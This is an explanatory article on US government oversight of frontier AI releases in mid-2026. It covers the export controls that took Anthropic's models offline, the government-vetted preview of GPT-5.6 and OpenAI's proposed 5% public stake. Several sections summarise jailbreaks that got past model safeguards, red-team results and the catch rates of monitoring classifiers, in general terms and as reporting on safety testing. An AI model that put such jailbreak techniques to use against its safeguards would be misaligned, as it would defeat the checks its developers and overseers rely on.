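# OpenAI's 5% government stake offer and Washington's delay of GPT-5.6

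## What was happening between Washington and the AI companies in June 2026?

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, launched an AI model named GPT-5.6 but, at the US government's request, let only about 20 organisations use it. On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake in the company. Many readers took the offer as a response to the delay in the model's wider release, because the two events were only six days apart and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had dealt with some of the same officials over both. Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, put the two in one headline.

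Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 launch, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic, a close rival of OpenAI, to take its two best models offline worldwide. Anyone at OpenAI weighing a government request in late June would have known that the government could do this to an AI company.

### The companies and the officials

OpenAI and Anthropic, San Francisco companies that sell access to AI models, were both preparing to list on the stock market in June 2026. OpenAI's March funding round valued it at $852 billion. Anthropic, run by Dario Amodei, was valued at $965 billion in its latest round, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026).

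Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick heads the department that administers export controls, the US rules that restrict foreigners' access to a technology. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Major developers have voluntary agreements that let CAISI test their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

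Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the lead on Anthropic's most powerful models, largely because of what a cyberattack could do to the financial system, although he does not directly oversee AI testing. By mid-June he was at odds with Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director. Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent's side thought Cairncross was too slow, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A company releasing a new model had to satisfy several offices that disagreed about who should do what.

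### Why Mythos alarmed officials

In 2026, officials were worried about the ability of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, to find and exploit flaws in software. Some flaws let an outsider crash a machine, read its files or take control of it. Finding such a flaw has long taken rare skill, and so has writing an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to attack. A model that does both cheaply can help the software's owner fix the flaw or help a criminal or a foreign intelligence service use it, depending on who gets to it first.

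On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had such a model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to a group of large technology and finance firms, including Amazon and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important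 software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable.

Officials acted at once on these descriptions, though they were the company's own account of its product. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the biggest US banks to the Treasury at short notice on the day of the announcement. Later that week, National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out".

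Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration because it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, the government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it had never given a US business. Some of the people who spoke to Bloomberg took Powell's presence at the bank meeting as a sign that the alarm over Mythos was separate from that dispute.

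### The June 2 order

President Trump did not turn this alarm into a procedure until June. On 21 May, he cancelled a signing event for an executive order because he disliked the text, PBS reported, and told journalists he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Infighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the testing should be delayed the order by several weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

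The third section of the June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), deals with new models. In it, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting Cairncross and others. The term is narrower than "frontier model" because it depends only on cyber ability, so a model that led the world in medicine or law could fall outside it.

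The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. Developers can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. In the text, the 30 days run up to the model's release to "other trusted partners", which comes before the public release. News reports often describe them as running up to the public release instead.

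Trump also specified that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from treating the order as a source of licensing power, but it doesn't affect any powers they hold under other laws. In the White House fact sheet accompanying the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the administration added that it was "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

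The 60 days ran out on 1 August, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The agencies were therefore still building the framework throughout June, and companies had no published procedure to follow.

### The export controls on Anthropic

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the general public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests that look like hacking. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says that Anthropic notified the government of the release date several times and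 that officials raised no objection.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Bessent. Herrera and Nolan, whose sources gave this account, add that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including other companies'. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

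Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says that on a 1 p.m. call, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote the next day that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it, according to Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026). Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The models were offline by about 10 p.m.

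Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the copy described in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not explicitly order a shutdown. Under the export rules, giving a foreign person in the United States access to a controlled technology counts as a "deemed export". An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident. The licence requirement could therefore apply to customers inside the United States and to Anthropic's own engineers if they were foreign persons.

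Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the only sure way to obey was to switch the models off for everyone, including Americans. Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising what the letter meant in practice, and Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

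The directive is dated 12 June 2026. Bloomberg saw that date on the letter, and Anthropic announced its arrival that evening. Four members of Congress used the same date when they wrote to Lutnick six days later (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Some reports are less precise. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) places the controls in "early June", and Herrera and Nolan count four days from Fable's launch, which would make it the 13th. The 12 June date puts the controls ten days after the 2 June order, two weeks before OpenAI's restricted launch and 20 days before the Financial Times report.

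Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Amazon's jailbreak may have prompted the controls without being the only reason for them. A source told Albergotti that the White House suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos; Anthropic said nobody had raised this in the talks about the controls. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the NSA had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had told officials that it was adding some 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms firm with suspected Chinese ties.

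The legal basis was untested, because the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, as the law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still pending in Congress. Lutnick had also cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries to justify a ban covering all foreigners. One of Anthropic's customers sued. Anthropic objected publicly but complied within five hours and sent engineers to Washington.

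### How the models came back

The engineers had to deal with a flaw that Anthropic did not consider serious. When the company reran the tests in Amazon's report, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon had got Fable 5 to write one working demonstration of an attack, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could write it too. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it also had outside support. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with its contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter backing Anthropic's position, according to Reuters.

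Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to catch the technique. By Anthropic's figures, it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged the company's changes inadequate and that this led to further fixes. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless CAISI thought the safeguards were strong in general but still wanted this particular weakness fixed.

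Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for official testing. Some of this was not new, since the company had been sharing models with government testers for nearly two years. But its best products were now under a ban, and Lutnick cited a commitment of this kind when he began to relax the controls.

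He did so in a second letter on 26 June, the day of OpenAI's restricted launch. The letter allowed a list of named organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5, but kept the controls on Fable 5. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations while Anthropic negotiated wider access.

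Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, given that the June 2 order was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the process in the order.

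## How was GPT-5.6 held back, and was it an order?

OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back because two White House offices asked it to. No order to the company has become public, but OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it. Lutnick, whose letter had taken Anthropic's models offline on 12 June, called Altman on 24 June and reportedly warned him not to go ahead until more agencies had agreed. OpenAI released the model to about 20 organisations on 26 June and to the general public on 9 July.

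### From private previews to a restricted launch

OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month before the launch, including in Altman's meetings with the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. A source told Axios that this work began before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI was therefore not simply reacting to that event.

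The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science. They asked OpenAI to limit the release while the administration built the testing framework called for in Trump's June 2 order. Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Its source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure that companies had adequate safeguards for models that powerful. The source denied that the administration was becoming more heavy-handed in general.

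The exact date of the request is not public. Altman told his staff about it at a question-and-answer session on Wednesday 24 June, according to The Information, which broke the story the next day. He said the federal government had asked for a staggered release and that complying was the best way to get the model to everyone soon.

Altman and Lutnick also spoke that Wednesday, and accounts of the conversation differ in tone. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relays The Information's reporting, says that OpenAI had already shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials when Lutnick called and warned the company not to move forward without sign-off from more agencies. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*, which also relies on The Information, says he warned against a public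 release without prior approval. Axios' source gave a milder account, saying Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

These accounts all come from unnamed people, and none mentions a penalty, but they agree that Lutnick expected government agencies to approve the model before OpenAI went further. If The Decoder's sequence is right, the White House offices had already obtained a limited release before Lutnick, whose department administers export controls, called and asked for further limits.

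In a memo to staff on Thursday, Altman said the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", and that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later". He added that OpenAI had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model".

The limited preview began on Friday 26 June and covered all three GPT-5.6 models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, a mid-priced version; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a small group "at their request", meaning the government's. It objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", saying that it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI said it was going along with the request for now because it thought this was the strongest path to wider availability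 within weeks.

### Who could use the model

The roughly 20 organisations got GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's programming interface, which lets developers build the model into their own software, and through Codex, its coding tool. ChatGPT users did not get it. Amazon's Bedrock, a platform where businesses rent AI models, also offered access, according to Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg.

At a briefing on the day of the launch, OpenAI's executives said the company had sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, according to Wired's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. They said they could not share details of how the White House was making its choices. OpenAI also did not name the customers at launch, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Outsiders therefore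 cannot tell what criteria officials used or whether they ever turned a company down.

OpenAI's descriptions of the arrangement do not quite match. Its public statement refers to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI merely told officials who they were. Altman wrote in a memo the day before that the government was "approving" each customer, which means it could also refuse. The memo is probably the better guide, because Altman was telling employees what they would have to work with, while the public statement had to be acceptable to the officials whose agreement OpenAI still needed.

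Axios reported that OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect to need government approval for each customer or to start with only about 20. OpenAI also gave its own reason for "a phased release", saying that the model was a large step up in ability and that tests could not capture every way people might use it or combine it with other tools. It might well have launched the model gradually without any government request. OpenAI did not publish the date it would have chosen, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the government caused.

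Some developers outside OpenAI had been using the model before the preview. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, one software executive says he had tested it for months. Another, Theo Browne of the chatbot company T3 Chat, describes how badly he missed it "when we lost access to 5.6". The restriction may have cut off some existing testers, although the part of Browne's post that Axios quotes does not say why he lost access.

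Even a short delay costs a developer money. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in an essay quoted by Willison (2026) that a lab has only a few months after a release before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. If that window lasts three months, a 13-day delay uses up about a seventh of it. Ball added that companies are building $100 billion data centres assuming they can sell to the whole world, and that nobody would build one to serve the hundred or so customers a government allows.

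### How dangerous was the model?

OpenAI rates dangerous abilities under its own Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the general release, rates all three models "High" for cyber ability, one level below the top rating, "Critical".

The evidence for "High" includes capture-the-flag challenges, in which the contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI picked 63 challenges that an earlier model had rarely solved, and Sol scored 96.7%. These are puzzles with known solutions, so OpenAI used a harder test to decide whether Sol was "Critical". It gave Sol a lot of computing power and several days to look for flaws in the source code of real, widely used and well-defended software. The targets included Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is built on.

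Sol found bugs in the browsers and turned some of them into "exploitation primitives", the building blocks of an attack, such as the ability to read or alter memory that should be out of reach. But it did not combine them into a full-chain exploit, an attack that works from beginning to end. According to the system card, the model searched widely enough but was poor at judging which leads deserved a serious effort and at turning a crash into something an attacker could control. OpenAI counted this as evidence against a "Critical" rating.

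The test measured what the model could do on its own. It is weaker evidence of what a skilled attacker could do with the model's help, since a person might supply the judgement that Sol lacked. This limitation was part of OpenAI's argument for a phased release.

Outside testers disagreed somewhat about how big a step GPT-5.6 was. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Sol on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous model. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small business networks with weak security, if someone had already given it network access and told it to attack. Irregular, a security company, found Sol equal to or slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. Sol solved 19 of the 197 challenges in Irregular's test on current software and hardware, and none of the most difficult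 ones. It did find some serious, previously unknown flaws, including one that let users with read-only access to a widely used database change and delete its data.

OpenAI's own results give some support to the claim that the model was "Mythos-like". On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, guessed that GPT-5.6 would be good without being in the same class as Mythos. He expected people to confuse the ability to reproduce one of Mythos's findings with the ability to do everything Mythos could.

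The results give the government a reasonable case for caution about Sol but a much weaker one for restricting Luna. Luna scored lower on the capture-the-flag challenges than GPT-5.5, which was already available to the public.

### Did the safeguards work?

To limit misuse of these abilities, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to refuse harmful requests and added separate systems that monitor conversations and can block an answer while the model is writing it. It says Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models, but sometimes interfere with legitimate work.

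OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated attacks, looking for universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards on many different forbidden requests without the attacker having to adapt them each time. GPUs are the chips that run AI models, and OpenAI's figure is based on the Nvidia A100, an older model. One A100 would need about 80 years to do the same work.

OpenAI tried its best universal jailbreak on a set of hacking tasks. With the blocking systems off, the model completed 83.0% of them, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak did not make the model less capable. With the blocking systems on, it completed 10.0%. That figure fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

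That zero applies to one attack, after engineers had fixed the system against it. The UK institute's testers found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round, often within hours, though OpenAI had given them an unusual amount of help, including the exact wording of its rules and a live view of what the monitoring system flagged. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. On OpenAI's own set of deliberately difficult examples, the monitoring system caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber cases.

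OpenAI released the model with these weaknesses on record. It argued that an attacker would have to get past several barriers in a row, and that defenders stood to gain more than attackers from having the model.

### What the government tested

CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. Roytburg and Nolan reported on the day the preview began that OpenAI had also planned two more weeks of attack testing by human experts.

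Altman told CNBC (2026) on 9 July that the officials he had worked with were Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross, and that the government's technical ability had impressed him. Asked whether OpenAI had to make changes, he replied "Yes, of course". He said officials would find something and OpenAI would either fix it or explain why it thought the model was behaving well. He called this "a collaborative back and forth" that led to "many changes".

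Smillie (2026) notes in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* that Altman did not say what the changes were. The system card does not describe them either. Its chapters on cyber ability and safeguards have sections on the UK institute's work but none on CAISI's, and it presents the drop from 10% to zero as a result of OpenAI's own testing. CAISI sometimes publishes its findings, as it did on 8 July with a 21-page report on a Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). There appears to be no such public report on GPT-5.6.

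The claim that the review made GPT-5.6 safer therefore rests mostly on Altman's word. He may well be right, since four private testing companies and the UK institute also found things for OpenAI to fix. But he had reason to praise the review, because he had a product to launch that day and expected to take his next model to the same officials soon.

### The release

On Tuesday 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. Late that night OpenAI announced that all three models would come out on Thursday. Until then it was "expanding preview access globally", according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began and about when Altman's memo had said it would.

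The restrictions that stayed in place were OpenAI's own. It limited the most sensitive cyber and biological abilities to users it had vetted, such as security researchers who verify their identity.

### Request or order?

The White House denied that it had cleared anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios. The official said that decisions about when and how widely to release a model "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing or meetings with government experts are voluntary. The official cited the June 2 order, in which Trump ruled out mandatory licensing.

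The statement is accurate about the order and consistent with OpenAI's public language. OpenAI spoke of a request, and Roytburg and Nolan note that it described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. There is no sign that OpenAI received anything like the letter Lutnick sent Anthropic.

The statement is hard to believe, though, as an account of what happened between 24 June and 9 July. Altman told his staff that the government was approving customers one at a time. At the launch of the preview, OpenAI said officials supported a wider release as long as the extra testing raised no concerns, so the release depended on the result. According to Smillie, OpenAI later said it had a green light from US government leadership. When CNBC's interviewer referred to a "government approval process", Altman answered without correcting her.

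Both sides had reasons to describe the same events differently. The administration had promised not to license AI models, so it could not easily admit to approving one. OpenAI gained from saying it had approval, because that would make it awkward for the government to object to the model later.

OpenAI had seen this happen to Anthropic over Fable 5, even though officials had reportedly raised no objection before the release, so it could not treat their silence as consent. It had a strong interest in getting clear approval from every agency that mattered, even if no law required it. Lutnick did not have to threaten anything when he called on 24 June, because Altman knew what Lutnick had done to Anthropic 12 days earlier.

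Some evidence suggests the threat was weaker than this makes it look. In June, Lawfare, a website on law and national security, noted reports that the government had no plans to put similar export controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. OpenAI was also on better terms with the administration than Anthropic was. Altman might have been able to refuse without serious consequences. But refusing would have put his company's main product at risk shortly before a planned stock market listing, to avoid a delay he expected to last a couple of weeks.

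Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* makes a similar point about a White House request to Anthropic. The company could in theory have ignored it, but doing so might have made a poor relationship worse. The government could put the same kind of pressure on OpenAI, and it had recently shown what it could do. OpenAI had the legal right to refuse the GPT-5.6 request, but refusing would have been risky. OpenAI agreed, so it is unknown whether the government would have punished a refusal.

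### The "informal licensing" criticism

Critics say such requests amount to a licensing system that was never enacted. Ball, quoted by Roytburg and Nolan, argued that the country had been running such a system informally since Mythos appeared, without consistent rules, clear limits on official power or transparency. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, said the government was "repurposing existing legal authorities into what is effectively a backdoor licensing regime".

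Iwry made his remark before the GPT-5.6 launch, about the ban on Anthropic's models, and it fits that case better. Lutnick relied on an existing law for the ban. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the ban the preclearance regime that Trump had ruled out in the June 2 order. With GPT-5.6, officials do not seem to have used any legal authority. Ball's description covers both cases because he is complaining about the lack of rules.

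Under an ordinary licensing system, a company can read the criteria, expect an answer by a certain date and challenge a refusal in court. OpenAI had none of these protections in June. An informal request may be harder to challenge than a ban. One of Anthropic's customers could sue over the export controls because they were a government decision, but when a company agrees to a request, a court has very little to review. According to Roytburg and Nolan, critics also worry that officials with no published criteria can favour some companies over others.

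Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, another think tank, expects the uncertainty to slow the whole industry. In a blog post quoted by Tom's Hardware, he argued that companies will "slow-walk new models" if the government can impose export controls without explaining why.

The government says there is no licensing system, formal or informal, because companies take part by choice. While the preview was being arranged, a spokesperson said only that the White House was working with the labs on "shared approaches" to the challenges of the technology. Officials could point out that the review was short and that the agencies still had until 1 August to finish the framework. This is a fair defence of improvising for a few weeks, but it does not answer Ball's complaint about transparency, because the government has not explained how it chose the first 20 customers or what would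 have led it to object to the release.

Altman sounded less troubled than the critics. He told CNBC that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair, quick", and he expected the next review to go more smoothly now that OpenAI knew the process.

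## What did OpenAI propose to give the government?

OpenAI suggested giving the US government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion, under a plan in which every leading American AI developer would give the same percentage. The shares would go into a fund that pays the public. OpenAI does not appear to have published these terms, which come from a Financial Times article of 2 July that relied on two people familiar with the talks. The reported terms omit most of the details a contract would need.

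### The terms in the FT report

Altman has suggested giving the government a 5% equity stake in OpenAI "in early conversations with the administration", according to an FT report quoted in the essay *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*. An equity stake is part ownership of a company, so its value rises and falls with the company's. Altman had argued that giving the public such a stake was the best way to share the gains from AI.

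The talks had not yet produced terms the government could accept, as an offer normally would, though some headlines reported an offer, such as The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). The Financial Times described the talks as early and "conceptual", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. A person familiar with the talks told Axios much the same for *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. The 5% figure may not have been firm either, since Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1% to 5%.

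Altman and other executives suggested that OpenAI and the other main US developers each put 5% of their shares into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, according to the Italian news agency AGI's *OpenAI valuta di cedere il 5% al governo Usa* (2026). The other contributors might include Anthropic, Google and Meta. Tom's Hardware reported that Altman had raised the idea with Trump, Lutnick and Bessent. OpenAI would donate its shares.

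The Next Web reports that nobody had settled what voting rights the shares would carry, who would run the fund, or how a private company would transfer equity to the Treasury. The FT's sources gave no timeline. There is also no public answer on whether the government could sell its shares, or whether its 5% would shrink when OpenAI issued more shares to later investors.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have gone ahead alone. It was proposing to give up a great deal if it was willing to go first, but it would probably never have had to give up anything if its 5% depended on Google and Meta giving theirs.

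### How the Alaska fund works

Alaska set up its Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of its oil wealth. The state constitution requires at least a quarter of oil and mineral royalties to go into the fund, which invests the money in stocks and other assets. The state can spend only the fund's earnings, part of which goes to the state budget and part to residents as an annual dividend.

Alaska's dividend varies a lot. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a national AI fund, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, lists payments of $3,284 per person in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Alaska's legislature decides how much of the state fund's earnings residents get, so the dividend depends on state politics as well as markets.

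Alaska's fund invests oil money across many other industries, so the state will still have an income if oil fails. The proposed AI fund would begin with shares in a handful of companies in the same business. To get the same protection, it would have to sell many of those shares and invest in other industries.

Alaska's fund also receives cash, while OpenAI's shares would produce none until the company paid dividends or the fund holding them sold some. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubted that AI companies would pay normal dividends "for a very long time". "So if you're taking some sort of equity share, what does that even mean?" he asked in an interview for *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026).

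### The fund in OpenAI's April paper

In a policy paper published in April 2026, OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund, a government-run investment fund whose returns go to citizens. Reports also call this a sovereign wealth fund. OpenAI describes the paper's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" on its web page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

The fund was meant to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no stocks. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* explains that if machines do more of the work, more of the income goes to their owners, and people who live on wages fall behind. Giving everyone a share of the ownership is one way to prevent that.

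According to The Decoder, the fund would hold diversified, long-term assets in AI companies and the broader economy. SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026) adds that it would back both companies that build AI and businesses that use it, and that its returns could go to households.

The April fund is quite different from a fund made up of 5% of each lab, because it would still gain if AI made banks and hospitals more profitable while competition among the labs wiped out their profits.

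The two plans may also differ in who pays. Under the April paper, policymakers and AI companies would work together to seed the fund, according to a Financial Times article that the blog Awesome Capital (2026) reposted. That wording could allow for public money. Semafor's *Inside Altman’s pitch on government AI stake* says the April fund would hold donated equity, which is closer to the plan the FT described in July. The July plan specified the size of the stake, and the companies would supply all of the starting capital.

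### What Bessent and Lutnick wanted

The administration had not agreed on where any shares should go. Bessent favoured using them to seed Trump Accounts, investment accounts for Americans under 18, while Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, according to Mueller. Altman had originally imagined a hybrid of Trump Accounts and the Alaska fund, which had elements of both men's preferences.

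The United States has about 73 million people under 18, so splitting $42.6 billion among their accounts would give each about $580 in shares, and adults would get nothing. A fund like Alaska's could pay everyone, but the payments would be much smaller.

Neither vehicle was ready to use. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic points out that existing accounts of this kind can hold only index funds, which track a whole market, not stakes in AI companies. Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, but officials had dropped a broader plan for one the year before because of concern about the national debt. Donated shares would avoid part of that problem, since the government would not have to borrow to buy them.

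### What 5% would be worth

At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, a 5% stake comes to $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of 340 million Americans.

A fund meant to last would pay out only a small part of its value each year. At 4%, that would be about $1.7 billion, or $5 per person. OpenAI's value would have to rise tenfold, to more than $8 trillion, for the annual payment to reach $50.

If Anthropic also contributed 5%, at its $965 billion valuation, that would add about $48 billion and bring the yearly payment to nearly $11. Contributions from Google and Meta would raise both figures further.

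These sums are rough. The $852 billion valuation is based on what investors paid for a small part of OpenAI in March, and a fund that tried to sell $42.6 billion of shares might get less for them. The stock market could also value the company very differently once it lists. Still, no plausible correction would raise $5 a year enough to make up for a lost job. A plan of this size could give Americans a small interest in OpenAI's success, but it could not do much about the inequality described in the April paper.

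### Who would give up the shares

There is no public account of where the 5% stake in OpenAI would come from. The company could issue new shares, or existing owners could give up some of theirs.

To give the government a 5% stake by creating new shares, OpenAI would have to increase its share count by slightly more than 5%. Suppose OpenAI has 100 shares. If it issues five more to the government, the government owns five out of 105, or 4.76%. For the government to own exactly 5%, the original 100 shares must make up 95% of the new total. That total is 100 divided by 0.95, or about 105.26, so OpenAI has to create about 5.26% more shares.

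Everyone who already owns part of OpenAI would then own a smaller part. Each holding would shrink to 95% of its former percentage:

| Owner | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 24.7% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 25.65% |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | 44.65% |
| US government | 0% | 5% |

The foundation's figure comes from The Next Web and Microsoft's from Fortune (2025). Both date from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. The March funding round has probably lowered them a little, but the proportions are still similar.

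When a company raises money by issuing shares, its existing owners hold a smaller percentage of it, but the company is worth more because it has the new investor's cash. The government would pay nothing, so the existing owners' stakes would lose 5% of their value. The foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, which is valued at $852 billion, so it would lose about $11 billion. Because the foundation is a nonprofit, about a quarter of the gift to the public would come from money already set aside for charitable purposes.

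If the foundation gave the whole 5% from its own shares, it would give up about a fifth of them, and the other owners would lose nothing.

### How the Sanders bill compares

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wanted the public to own 50% of each AI company. His bill, S. 4825, which he introduced on 18 June, two weeks before the FT report, would impose a one-time tax that the companies would pay in new shares. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more to the government, halving every existing owner's percentage.

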